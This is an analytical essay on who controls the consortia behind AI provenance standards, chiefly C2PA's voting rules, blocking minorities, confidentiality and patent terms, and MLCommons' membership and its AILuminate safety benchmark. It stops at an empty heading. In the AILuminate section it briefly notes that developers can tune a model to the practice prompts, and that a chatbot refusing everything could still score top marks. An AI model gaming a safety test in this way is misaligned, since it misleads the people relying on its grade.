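# Who controls the consortia that set AI provenance standards: membership, votes and capture

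## What provenance consortia decide and what capture would mean

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a file, dataset or AI output. Strangers can use the record only if the software that writes it and the software that reads it follow the same rules on its format, its required contents and whose signatures count. Most of these rules are set by private consortia, which are bodies, usually funded by their members, that write technical standards outside the national and international standards system. Their members tend to include the companies whose products the standards would constrain: makers of cameras, editing software and AI models, and owners of social platforms. This raises the questions of whether those companies control the rules meant to bind them and how an outsider could tell.

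In media provenance the main consortium is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The public name for its technology is Content Credentials.

### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera's software records statements about the picture, such as the device, the time and the fact that a camera captured it. It also runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one pixel produces a different string. The software then bundles the statements with the hash and signs the bundle with a private key to produce the manifest. Under the rules in C2PA's white paper (2025), every manifest must contain at least a list of actions ("created", "edited") and the hash that ties it to its file.

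A signature on its own shows only that the holder of some key signed. To link the key to a known product, the camera maker gets a signing certificate from a certificate authority, which first reviews evidence about the product's security. Websites use the same kind of certificate to identify themselves to browsers. A tool that checks the signature looks for the authority on a trust list, which names the certificate issuers the tool accepts. C2PA keeps its own trust list, separate from those used by browsers and Adobe's PDF software. If the issuer is not on the list, the tool will not mark the signature as trusted, even if it is mathematically sound.

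The photographer sends the picture to a news agency, where an editor crops it. If the editing software supports the standard, it writes a second manifest that contains the first. If it doesn't, the crop goes unrecorded and the old hash no longer matches the image. The agency can still sign the cropped version, and C2PA notes in its explainer that whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the missing step.

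The agency then posts the picture on a social platform, where the record often disappears because many platforms drop the manifest when they resize and recompress images. LinkedIn displays a "cr" pin that users can click for details, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, found that the image LinkedIn serves has lost its manifest, so users cannot check it independently. A partial remedy is a watermark, an invisible identifier embedded in the pixels that a tool can extract and use to look up a stored copy of the manifest. However, watermarks sometimes fail to match or match the wrong file. IPTC also points out that watermarks that can withstand deliberate removal are proprietary, because anyone could reverse a published algorithm. The open standard therefore depends on commercial vendors for its fallback.

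If everything works, the cryptography shows a reader who checks the picture only that the file has not changed since the last signature and that a product with an accepted certificate signed it. The photographer may still have staged the scene or written a false caption. Someone could even photograph a screen showing an AI-generated flood, and the camera would sign the result like any other photograph because, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* page acknowledges, a camera cannot analyse what it is photographing.

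There is less agreement about what a missing credential means. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a sufficient warning by itself. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon, in the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, found that missing metadata can already count against a file when software uses C2PA signals to gauge trust. Which view prevails matters even to a photographer with an older camera who has never heard of the consortium.

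### Why the record bears on safety

Most of the current demand for provenance standards comes from generative AI. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists misinformation, fraud and scams, misattribution, and the training of models on other models' output among the problems behind it. An insurer wants to know whether a photograph of a dented car came from a camera or an image generator, and a court has the same question about video evidence. In C2PA's own example, a human rights defender films police violence, an organisation removes the defender's identity from the record, and the surviving credential makes the footage more likely to be admissible. The World Privacy Forum also describes using the technology to support photographs of election events and conflict zones, where a forgery can do damage before anyone debunks it.

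For AI outputs, the record works mainly as a label. TikTok reads manifests when users upload files and automatically marks a video as AI-generated if the manifest identifies it as such. In July 2026 C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items, but that figure combines credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, and doesn't show how much the credentials contributed. Such labels could also help a developer keep AI output out of a training set. Creators can also attach a machine-readable refusal to let anyone train on a work. According to IPTC, the European Commission is considering one such format, which a separate working group built on C2PA, as it decides which opt-out signals to recognise under the EU AI Act.

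The companies best placed to write these records do not always want to. Fábrega and colleagues argue that disclosure conflicts with AI providers' business interests, and they cite reports that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly because it might reduce use. Even so, by July 2026 IPTC listed OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft as companies that embed Content Credentials in what their AI tools generate. The conflict still gives AI companies a reason to care what a provenance standard requires, and how strictly.

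### Three bodies that write the rules

C2PA grew out of two projects from 2019. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with the New York Times and Twitter to give creators a way to claim authorship. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times started Project Origin to help audiences confirm that a news item came from its stated publisher. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic set up C2PA as a single body to write the technical standard, while the two older groups continued to promote adoption (C2PA, 2021). C2PA is legally a project of the Joint Development Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Its steering committee has the final say over the specification. Since 2025, C2PA has also run a conformance programme, through which it declares that a product meets the specification. By mid-2026 it had more than 400 members below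 the steering committee.

MLCommons is an engineering consortium best known for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It also writes safety benchmarks. Its main contribution to provenance is Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. Publishers can use it to state who made a dataset, where the data came from and on what terms others may use it.

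Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, in 2016. Its members now also include charities, universities and news organisations. It publishes voluntary guidance, including a 2023 framework on how to make and disclose synthetic media responsibly. Its influence depends on companies choosing to follow that guidance, because it has no file format to enforce and no products to certify.

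None of the three is a formal standards body. In the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the members are national standards organisations, which must vote on a draft before it becomes an international standard. In a consortium, the members are usually the companies themselves, which gain a say by signing a membership agreement and, for the stronger forms of membership, paying a fee. This difference in who votes is little guide to the quality of the engineering. C2PA builds on ISO file formats, keeps a formal liaison with ISO and describes its working methods as the same consensus process that ISO uses. Company engineers also sit on the national committees that feed into ISO, so formal status is no guarantee against industry influence. Consortium specifications can also move into formal bodies, and the C2PA charter commits the consortium to promoting selected specifications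 "to become global standards". If a consortium's text reaches a formal body more or less complete, the national delegations will be reviewing choices that the consortium's members have already made.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His more useful point here is that an industry usually prefers control over the entry of rivals to cash, because it would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana protected railways with what looked like a road safety rule. They capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a lorry serving two or more railway stations, which competed with the railway, but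 allowed 14,000 pounds for one serving a single station.

Stigler was writing about the state, whose distinctive resource is the power to coerce. A consortium lacks that power, but it can come close when large platforms accept only the signatures it approves, or when a legislature writes its specification into law. A place on a trust list then begins to resemble a licence to operate, and the cost of certification can keep newcomers out.

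Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the usual modern source for a definition, calls regulation captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Applied to a consortium, capture means that those its rules are meant to bind repeatedly steer it away from the public interest and towards their own. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the public is still better off with the rules than without them, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace them. Evidence that companies have influenced a standard is therefore not automatically a reason to abandon it.

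A committee full of companies also doesn't prove capture. Camera makers know what a camera's processor can sign in a fraction of a second, and a provenance standard drafted without them would probably not work. Nor is it proof of capture if members benefit from the standard. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". They are just as strict about suggestive documents. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act because the commission it had created would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

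Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show industry action and intent strong enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift. They accept that a standard this strict will miss some real cases.

Capture is even harder to show in a consortium. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest off the statutes that Congress has passed, but a consortium has only a charter that its founders wrote. Public interests in provenance can also conflict, because a fuller record helps an investigator but may expose a source. C2PA's own study of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum cites, includes loss of control over personal information and the enforced suppression of speech. A committee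 that makes a field optional might therefore be protecting dissidents, sparing its members some work, or both.

Showing that a body is *not* captured is even harder. Its voting record may look clean only because nobody bothers to propose what the largest members would refuse.

### A test for the finished rule

Motives are hard to document, so it helps to have a test that starts from the text of the standard instead. A standard resists incumbents, meaning the established companies whose products or costs it would affect, if it protects non-members, burdens at least some voting members, and is mandatory, with compliance checked by someone other than the parties it binds. The burden on voting members is the most informative condition, because adopting a rule that every voter already meets is no evidence that the body can overrule its members, even if the rule is excellent.

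In an invented case, a consortium whose voters include two large social platforms adopts a rule that a platform receiving an image with a valid manifest must keep the manifest attached to every copy it displays. The rule protects the freelance photographer and her readers, none of whom belong to the consortium. It also burdens the two platforms, which have to rebuild the software that resizes images. Whether it meets the remaining condition depends on its wording and enforcement. If the text uses "should" instead of "must", a platform can ignore it. If each platform certifies its own compliance, enforcement depends on the platform's honesty. The rule passes if an outside laboratory uploads test images every few months, downloads what users see and publishes the failures.

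If the rule also exempted any platform that runs its own archive of manifests, and both voting platforms already had one, the laboratory would still make its visits and photographers would still get some protection, but the burden would shift to smaller platforms with no vote. That would be close to Stigler's lorries. It would not yet satisfy Carpenter and Moss, because an archive might be a good technical substitute for an attached manifest, and the engineers may have proposed the exemption for that reason. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know who asked for the exemption, who objected, and whether the rule could have passed without the two platforms' votes.

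## Counting the votes in C2PA

Whether a rule could have passed without the votes of two platforms depends partly on who has a vote, how large a majority the rule needs and whether absent members count. For C2PA, an outsider can work this out from the public member list and the membership agreement, which is the same for every member.

The newer text of the agreement is the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), dated 29 October. Older descriptions of C2PA's voting rules rely on version 5.0.1 of the agreement, which had different rules on who counts as a voter, what members can appeal and how they can withhold patents. Under both versions, the steering committee can adopt a new charter on its own, and the charter takes effect 30 days later. General members and contributors therefore have no vote on the rules that set their rights.

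### Who has a vote

A steering member pays $35,000 a year and has a seat on the steering committee, which governs the project and gives final approval to specifications. A general member pays $5,000 and can join and vote in any of the working groups, which draft the specifications. A contributor pays nothing, can join only the working groups that the steering committee chooses, and cannot take part in formal votes.

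In a presentation for prospective members, C2PA described steering membership as "by invitation", general membership as by application and contributor membership as open to all. The charter opens participation to any party with "a direct and material interest" and commits C2PA to balance in its procedures, but it reserves no seats for any kind of member and doesn't limit how many can come from one industry.

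C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members in November 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. The 37 general members included the camera makers Canon, Leica and Nikon, the Associated Press, Samsung, Huawei, the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video. Several hundred others were contributors, which can comment on C2PA's drafts but cannot vote on them, including the New York Times and CBC/Radio-Canada, two of the four founders of Project Origin, whose work led to C2PA.

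A company and its affiliates share one vote, however many engineers they send. The agreement counts two firms as affiliates if one controls more than 50% of the other's voting stock or decision-making authority, or if the same owner controls both. This stops a conglomerate from gaining extra votes through its subsidiaries. The rule does not cover minority stakes, so Microsoft and OpenAI have one vote each, even though Microsoft was an early investor in OpenAI.

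### From draft to final specification

A specification starts in the technical working group, whose members adopt it as a draft and later approve it when they think it is finished. The steering committee decides at least 30 days later whether to make it final, though spelling corrections and new explanatory examples can skip the wait. The charter gives the working group no way to override a refusal.

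At both stages the members look for consensus first. The 2025 agreement defines consensus as general agreement and "the absence of sustained opposition", which need not mean unanimity. Under the agreement, the chair of the body concerned judges whether consensus exists, so a chair who decides that an objection has faded can declare a text approved without a vote.

The steering committee approves its own chair. Andrew Jenks, who held the post from the start, directs media provenance at Microsoft, according to the *Andrew Jenks* page of ITIF, a Washington think tank. By July 2026 the chair was Clement Wolf, who is director of responsible AI strategy in Google's trust and safety division, according to ITIF's *Clement Wolf* page. The chair's judgement decides most questions, and both men's employers are among the largest companies on the committee, though this doesn't show how either man ran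 meetings.

If consensus fails, the members vote, and a text passes only if at least 75% of all "active voting members" vote yes. Under the 2025 agreement, a member is active if, in the last three months, it attended one meeting, took part in one electronic vote or consensus decision, or proposed a contribution. Version 5.0.1 counted only members that had attended at least half of the last four meetings. Both versions count yes votes as a share of all eligible members, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

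The newer definition makes a text easier to block. Suppose the steering committee meets every two weeks, with eight members attending every meeting and the other three attending one in four. Under the old rule, those three would lose their votes, and six of the eight regulars could approve a text. Under the new rule, all 11 members count and nine must vote yes. Even if all eight regulars support a text, it fails if none of the other three returns a ballot.

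### Nine to pass, three to block

With all 11 steering members active, three quarters is 8.25, so a text needs nine yes votes and three members can block it. If some members lapse, a text needs eight votes with ten active voters, seven with nine, and six with eight, so blocking it still takes three members. If only seven voters are active, two can block.

In the hypothetical example, two platforms that opposed the rule on keeping manifests attached could not have blocked it in a committee of this size if all nine other members had supported it. C2PA's actual committee is less favourable to such a rule, because four of its members own large social or video platforms: Google (YouTube), Meta, Microsoft (LinkedIn) and TikTok. Only seven votes remain without them, so a duty to preserve manifests could pass only with the support of at least two of the four companies it would burden most.

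The result is similar for a broader group of seven companies that run platforms or sell generative models: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They can block any text but are two votes short of passing one. The other four members, the BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic, can also block any text but are five votes short of passing one. A text that goes to a vote therefore needs support from at least five of the seven and at least two of the other four.

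The other four members are not natural opponents of the technology companies, although together they have enough votes to block them. Sony sells cameras, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members* credits it with the first camcorder to support C2PA for video. Truepic sells tools for verifying images. Publicis is an advertising group with its own AI platform, as C2PA (2023) noted when it joined. All three are also incumbents whose products or costs the standard affects. They might well want stricter rules for social platforms and, equally, lenient ones for cameras or advertisements. The BBC is the only news organisation on the committee, and it would need two allies to block anything.

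General members have more weight in the working groups. If all 48 paying members joined the technical working group and stayed active, a text would need 36 yes votes to pass. The 37 general members could pass it alone, even if one of them voted against it. The 11 steering members could not block it there, since that would take 13 votes, but three of them could block it a month later in the steering committee.

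General members' real power is a veto at the first stage. If they make up more than a quarter of a working group's active voters, they can hold back a draft that every steering member wants. Even that veto depends on the steering committee's restraint, because the committee must approve any change to a working group's charter, can adopt policies that bind all members, and can remove a member from a working group by a three-quarters vote.

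### From six founders to eleven members

The steering committee's membership has changed since six founders, including Arm and Intel, set up C2PA in February 2021. C2PA's *News* page records a series of later arrivals, beginning with Twitter in May 2021. Parsons writes in *Twitter joins the C2PA steering committee* that Twitter had already helped write the technical white paper behind the project. Sony joined in March 2022, when C2PA still listed Twitter and all six founders as steering members. When Publicis joined in June 2023, the consortium's announcement no longer named Arm or Twitter.

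Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined as steering members within eight months in 2024. C2PA (2024) still listed Intel as a steering member when Amazon joined that September. In July 2026 C2PA announced that TikTok had moved from general to steering membership. By November 2026 Arm was a general member, and Intel and X (formerly Twitter) were contributors with no vote.

The table sorts the steering members at each date by their present line of business. Every row uses the three-quarters rule, on the assumption that all members were active. The June 2023 row includes only the companies that C2PA named at the time.

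| Date | Steering members | Platform and AI companies | Others | Yes votes needed | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| March 2022 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| June 2023 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| September 2024 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| November 2026 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

On each of these dates, either group could block a text, but neither could pass one alone. Until 2023, the chip makers, camera makers, media companies and verification firms were one vote short of the majority needed to pass a text. They are now five votes short, and the platform and AI companies are two short.

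The BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic would keep their joint veto until another five platform or AI companies joined. They could lose it much sooner if two of them left or stopped taking part. Nine active voters would then remain, and the platform and AI companies could supply the seven yes votes needed to pass a text without anyone else.

Founders can leave the committee, as Arm and Intel did. C2PA announced each arrival on its news page but neither of these departures, so the reasons are unclear. The member list would look the same whether a company left to save the fee, lost interest or was voted off by the other committee members.

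### Demotion and expulsion

The steering committee can turn a steering member into a general member by a three-quarters vote that excludes the member in question. The change takes effect when that member's current term ends. The committee can also expel any member from the project by the same majority. The charter sets no delay for expulsion and does not list grounds for it.

These clauses weaken the blocking minority. Suppose eight of the 11 steering members want a text and three oppose it. The eight are one vote short of passing it, but they could move to expel one of the three. On the natural reading of the clause, the member facing expulsion can't vote and isn't counted in the total. Eight of the remaining ten votes would be enough to expel that member and then to pass the text.

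Four opponents would be safe, because the other seven members could not reach the eight votes needed to expel one of them. On paper, then, a veto needs at least four members to withstand retaliation. The BBC, Publicis, Sony and Truepic could sustain one, but only if all four voted together.

Nothing suggests that C2PA's members have ever used the clause this way. Companies that voted out a competitor to win an argument over a standard would invite an antitrust complaint, and the charter binds the project to the Joint Development Foundation's antitrust policy. Still, the clause might discourage a small company from holding out against eight larger ones.

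### Appeals

Version 5.0.1 allowed appeals against any steering committee decision. The chair considered each appeal with the committee "in good faith" and answered within a reasonable time. Under the 2025 agreement, only steering members can appeal against the committee. They have 30 days to appeal, and only for procedural errors such as a lack of due process. The chair alone resolves the appeal and must be impartial. The target for resolving it is 90 days, which the chair can extend.

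A steering member that thinks the chair was wrong to declare a consensus must complain to the same chair. Members of a working group, including contributors, are slightly better off, because their procedural appeals go to the steering committee. Nobody can appeal on the ground that a decision was bad for the public or technically mistaken.

No outside body reviews how C2PA makes its decisions. The Joint Development Foundation checks only that its projects respect its non-profit status, corporate purpose and policies, and otherwise treats them as independent. A member with a serious grievance could leave or sue in Delaware, whose law governs the contract.

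### What members may not disclose

Under the disclosure clause, nothing members say or submit in the project is confidential, even if they mark it confidential. This protects the other participants, since a company cannot reveal an idea in a meeting and later accuse them of misusing a secret. But members may not make any of this information public without the approval of the steering committee or the working group, unless the project has already published it.

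In practice, a member can use what it learns but cannot tell the public about it. A general member that loses an argument over a privacy safeguard cannot publish the minutes or name the companies that opposed it unless the working group agrees. Disclosing the steering committee's own discussions requires consensus or, when all members are active, nine votes, so three members that want to keep their position private can block it. The 2025 agreement also lets the committee add confidentiality rules for particular material.

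Non-members face a similar restriction. A working group can invite them to comment on a draft, but they must first sign an agreement not to share unpublished drafts. In version 5.0.1, this duty normally ended after five years. In the newer version, it lasts until the project publishes the material or consents in writing.

Such rules have ordinary reasons. Engineers from rival companies speak more freely when a half-formed proposal won't appear in the press, and a leaked draft can mislead people who build products from it. But Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to show what the industry did and what it intended. Members' votes and arguments are the most direct evidence of both in C2PA, which does not appear to publish any member's voting record.

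Members also need the steering committee's approval to submit a draft or final specification to another organisation, such as ISO or the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Under its charter, the working group is to consult the committee on how best to move specifications to such a body. Three steering members can therefore keep a specification out of a forum where national delegations or a wider membership could change it, or delay its submission until the text suits them.

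### A real limit on members: patents

Most of the clauses so far favour the companies with seats, but the patent terms do not. If a standard requires a technique that one company has patented, that company can charge everyone who follows the standard, or refuse a licence to a competitor. This would be an easier way for a member with many patents to profit from a standard than bending its technical rules.

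Under version 5.0.1, C2PA chose a licensing mode based on W3C's patent policy. Each company that joins the technical working group agrees to license, without royalties, any of its patents that an implementer could not avoid infringing. The licence is also open to non-members, so a start-up that writes a tool for signing photographs gets the same free licence as Google.

A company that resigns remains bound by its patent commitment for material that was already in a draft when it left, and anyone who buys its patents takes on the same duty. The 2025 agreement also extends the commitment to later versions of a specification if they use the patented technique in much the same way.

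A member can still withhold a patent by filing a notice that identifies it. The 2025 agreement, which keeps the W3C-based mode as an option, sets out a stricter procedure for its royalty-free modes. After a working group approves a draft, participants have 30 days to exclude patents, which helps to explain the wait before the steering committee's decision. A company cannot exclude a patent on its own proposal unless it withdrew the proposal within 30 days. It also cannot exclude a patent if it passed up an earlier chance to do so for the same material. The project must publish every valid exclusion with the final specification, so implementers can see which patents they still need to worry about.

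Together, these rules prevent a company from proposing its own patented method, waiting until camera makers depend on it and then charging them to use it. This protects people outside the consortium but costs members potential income.

The patent commitment binds only members that have joined the working group, so a steering member could stay out, avoid licensing its patents and still vote on final approval. A company's commitment also excludes specifications that the committee approved before the company joined the group. The licence covers only what the standard requires, so the owner of a proprietary watermark can still charge for it if the specification allows watermarks but does not require them.

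### What the charter cannot show

This arithmetic applies to contested votes, and most decisions probably never reach one. Under the agreement, members are supposed to seek consensus first, and people who expect to lose a vote have little reason to call one. If everyone knows that three large members would refuse a rule, its supporters may weaken it before anyone writes a draft, or never propose it. Those three members would then have blocked or weakened the rule without any record of it in the minutes or in public.

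A member's influence also depends on the staff it assigns. The charter gives each company one vote, but a company that assigns ten engineers to a specification will write more of it than one that sends a policy officer to the monthly call.

The rules reveal little about contested decisions such as whether a manifest can name the people involved in making a file. Early versions of the specification allowed this, but version 2.0, published in January 2024, removed it in what the drafters called a "philosophical change". The World Privacy Forum reports that their stated aim was to separate the record of how a file was made from the question of who made it. The change could protect people at risk, such as a photographer working under a repressive government, but some media organisations disliked it because they consider the publisher's identity the most important signal in the record. A month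 later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, took over the work on identity.

Google joined the steering committee only in February 2024, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined later, so none of them had a seat when version 2.0 appeared. If the committee had the same seven members as in June 2023, two firm objections would have been enough to send the draft back for more work. Perhaps nobody objected, or the publishers accepted the promise of a separate group as a compromise, or the chair judged that their opposition had not been sustained. The charter is compatible with all three explanations. The members who took part know which is true, but the disclosure clause requires them to get approval before they tell anyone else.

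## Who votes at MLCommons

MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, gives a vote to companies with at least ten staff, but a charity of the same size can pay the same dues and get no vote. C2PA, by contrast, gives a charity that pays the general member's fee the same working-group vote as a camera maker.

### The member classes

MLCommons' *Get Involved* page listed these classes in October 2025:

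| Class | Who belongs | Pays dues | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, large organisation | Companies with 500 or more staff | Yes | Yes |
| General, small organisation | Companies with 10 to 499 staff | Yes | Yes |
| General, academic | Faculty at non-profit academic institutions | No | Yes, after six months as an individual member |
| Automotive sponsor | Organisations interested only in automotive benchmarks | Yes | Limited |
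| Observer, large organisation | Non-profit and government bodies with 500 or more staff | Same as a large company | No |
| Observer, small organisation | Non-profit and government bodies with 10 to 499 staff, or larger ones less than five years old | Same as a small company | No |
| Observer, very small organisation | Any organisation with fewer than ten staff | No | None listed |
| Observer, individual | People the board approves | No | None listed |

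The board can also admit an organisation as a special observer for a limited number of months if this serves MLCommons' strategy.

A paying observer gets everything that a company of its size gets except a vote. A large human rights group or a government laboratory would therefore pay $90,000 a year, plus a joining fee, and have no vote. The BBC, which helps approve C2PA's specifications, would presumably be an observer at MLCommons, as would a university that joined as an institution. Professors, however, can join free as individuals and gain a vote six months later. They are the only full voters who do not represent a company.

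People who only want to follow the work can register as affiliates. They attend open working groups as silent participants and cannot submit benchmark results. Organisations on the US Bureau of Industry and Security's export-control lists can join as members, but only for open activities. In 2024, MLCommons' *Join Our Community* page said they could not chair a working group or sit on the board, so the Bureau has some influence over who can hold office.

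### The board

Voting members elect the board of directors and can stand for it. *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (Kanter, 2024), written by the executive director at the time, lists four winners for the 2024–2026 term, all re-elected. NVIDIA and Intel employees took the two general seats, the founder of the chip-software company Myrtle.ai took the small-organisation seat, and a Harvard professor took the academic seat.

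Reserved seats stop the largest companies from filling the whole board, a protection that C2PA's charter lacks. But none of the known seats is for charities or public bodies. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the board as balancing academia, small companies and large companies. When MLCommons (2021) announced its first new directors, it named nine people or employers on the board. Eight were companies: Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Graphcore, Intel, Myrtle.ai, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The ninth was the same Harvard professor. In that announcement, one Intel engineer replaced another "as a representative of Intel Corporation", which suggests that some seats in practice belong to the employer.

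Directors nevertheless have a legal duty to MLCommons itself. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and similar business leagues, not a charity. The first principle on its founding slides was to "Grow ML markets and make the world a better place". The founders therefore combined a commercial aim with the public interest, which is the standard for judging any charge of capture.

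The class list doesn't state the majority needed for elections or policy votes, so we can't use it to calculate a blocking minority like the three votes at C2PA. The founding slides state a preference for "grudging consensus" over 51–49 votes, especially on big decisions.

### Membership changes in the Federal Register

An antitrust law lets outsiders follow who joins and leaves MLCommons. Rivals who cooperate on research risk US antitrust lawsuits from competitors or customers, who can normally recover three times their losses if they win. Under specified circumstances, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits plaintiffs to actual damages if the venture has told the government who its members are. MLCommons first filed on 15 September 2020, according to a 2022 Federal Register notice.

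To extend the protection, MLCommons notifies the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission when its membership changes, and the Federal Register publishes the names. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* for February 2025 lists a company from Vallauris, France, and another from San Francisco. The March 2026 notice covered both arrivals and withdrawals, according to Govly's *Notice of MLCommons Association Membership Changes* (2026).

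The filings are less useful for counting votes. An early-2026 Federal Register notice lists many individual members, but under the class list, individuals have no vote unless they qualify as academics, so membership can grow without adding voters.

### Open groups and closed reviews

Most of the technical work happens in working groups, many of which admit people who cannot vote for the board. In October 2025, 11 of the 18 groups had no access requirements. The other seven, including the main MLPerf groups for training and running AI models, admitted only members and affiliates.

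Company employees lead many of the groups. Of the 19 people who won chairs in April 2024, 12 worked for companies, including three at Google. The rest included independent researchers and staff of Argonne National Laboratory, the Dana-Farber cancer institute and the University of Toronto. Under the current membership classes, organisations such as Argonne would have no vote, but their staff can chair a group.

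Croissant, the dataset description format, comes from one of the open groups. A librarian or a privacy charity can join the group without becoming a member and argue for stricter requirements on stating where data came from, so the list of membership classes is a poor guide to who shaped the format. Open admission also favours organisations that can pay someone to attend, and the people with the most time for dataset formats often work for companies that host datasets or train models on them.

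Membership matters more in MLPerf, where companies run the speed tests on their own machines and submit the results with their code. Under MLCommons' 2024 rules, the submitters also judge one another's results. They inspect the submissions, file objections and try to settle them by consensus in a review committee. If they can't agree, each submitting company has one vote and a simple majority decides.

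A company can vote on an objection to its own result. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", because the company's competitors vote too. Officials whose organisations have submitted nothing can vote only to break a tie. If none of them is able and willing to vote, a random number generator breaks the tie. Two thirds of the submitters must agree to depart from the rules or to exclude a submission that conflicts with the benchmark's purpose. In a round with 20 submitters, that means 14 votes.

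The rules also let companies withdraw embarrassing results before the public sees them. In the model schedule, the chair circulates a summary of the results half an hour after the submission deadline, and companies can withdraw some or all of their results until the third week of review. A chip maker can therefore see how it compares with its rivals before deciding whether to withdraw. The committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, and MLCommons later deletes the private submission repository.

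### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

In December 2024, MLCommons launched AILuminate, a benchmark of how often chatbots give harmful answers. It shows how the consortium behaves when it grades its own members' products, though it is not a provenance standard. MLCommons's partner on the benchmark is the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency.

The benchmark covers 12 hazards. Four are violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime and child sexual exploitation. The other eight are indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

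An open working group chose the hazards by consensus. Its participants came from companies that build models and from organisations that don't sell any. The lead author of the AILuminate paper works at NVIDIA, and other authors work at Google, Meta, Intel, universities, the safety organisation SaferAI and the European Commission's AI Office. Peter Mattson, a Google employee, was president of MLCommons and an elected chair of the group. The paper lists two academics as the other chairs.

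For an official test, MLCommons sends the chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in one language, 1,000 for each hazard. Several specialised language models then classify whether each answer violates the guidelines, and people check a small sample. The developer does not have to hand over its code, and it never learns which of these prompts its system failed.

The grade depends mainly on how a system compares with a reference system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* bases the comparison on two "accessible" systems. MLCommons' FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes the reference models as among the safest available open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

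Suppose the reference system gives 120 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts. A chatbot with more than 360 violating answers is graded Poor, one with more than 180 and up to 360 is Fair, one with 60 to 180 is Good, and one with fewer than 60 is Very Good. Only Excellent has an absolute threshold, which is violations in less than 0.1% of answers, or fewer than 12.

On this scale, a company's most expensive model could give 170 harmful answers where the small reference system gives 120, and still be rated Good. MLCommons describes Good in one place as "a competitive level of safety" and in another as "the minimum acceptable level of safety", which a buyer could read very differently.

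The benchmark tests only single questions and answers, so it misses harm that builds up over a conversation. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could earn the top grade, though MLCommons considers such a system an outlier.

### Who pays, who gets tested and who can publish

Members' dues support MLCommons as a whole, and sponsors contribute to AILuminate. For the first round, MLCommons picked the vendors of greatest public interest and worked with each to choose one leading model and one cheaper or more accessible model. It also offered to include sponsors' systems in the public results. A sponsor that wasn't one of the chosen vendors could presumably avoid a public grade by declining.

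According to the launch statement in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), none of the tested models had advance access to the prompts or any access to the evaluator. In early 2025, MLCommons announced a policy on which systems it would test in future. It would give developers notice and a practice test, but wanted to balance this against promptly testing as many systems on the market as possible. It did not promise in the announcement that developers could withdraw. If MLCommons tests and names systems without their developers' consent, AILuminate is much harder on its funders than MLPerf is.

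The practice test gives developers a good idea of their likely grade. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes the online version as "a very close approximation" of the official test, with the same private evaluator. A company that expects a grade of Fair can improve its model before the official test. That helps the public if the model becomes safer in general, but not if it only does better on the practice prompts. MLCommons asks developers not to train on those prompts and keeps the official ones separate, which reduces the benefit of cheating but doesn't remove it.

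MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, even from the demonstration version, whose 1,200 prompts are openly licensed, or to compare AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks. It makes sense to keep unofficial scores out of advertisements, because a developer may have used a weaker evaluator or trained on the prompts, but the ban also applies to a university laboratory that wants to report a sponsor's poor score on the public practice set.

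### What changed in 2025 and 2026

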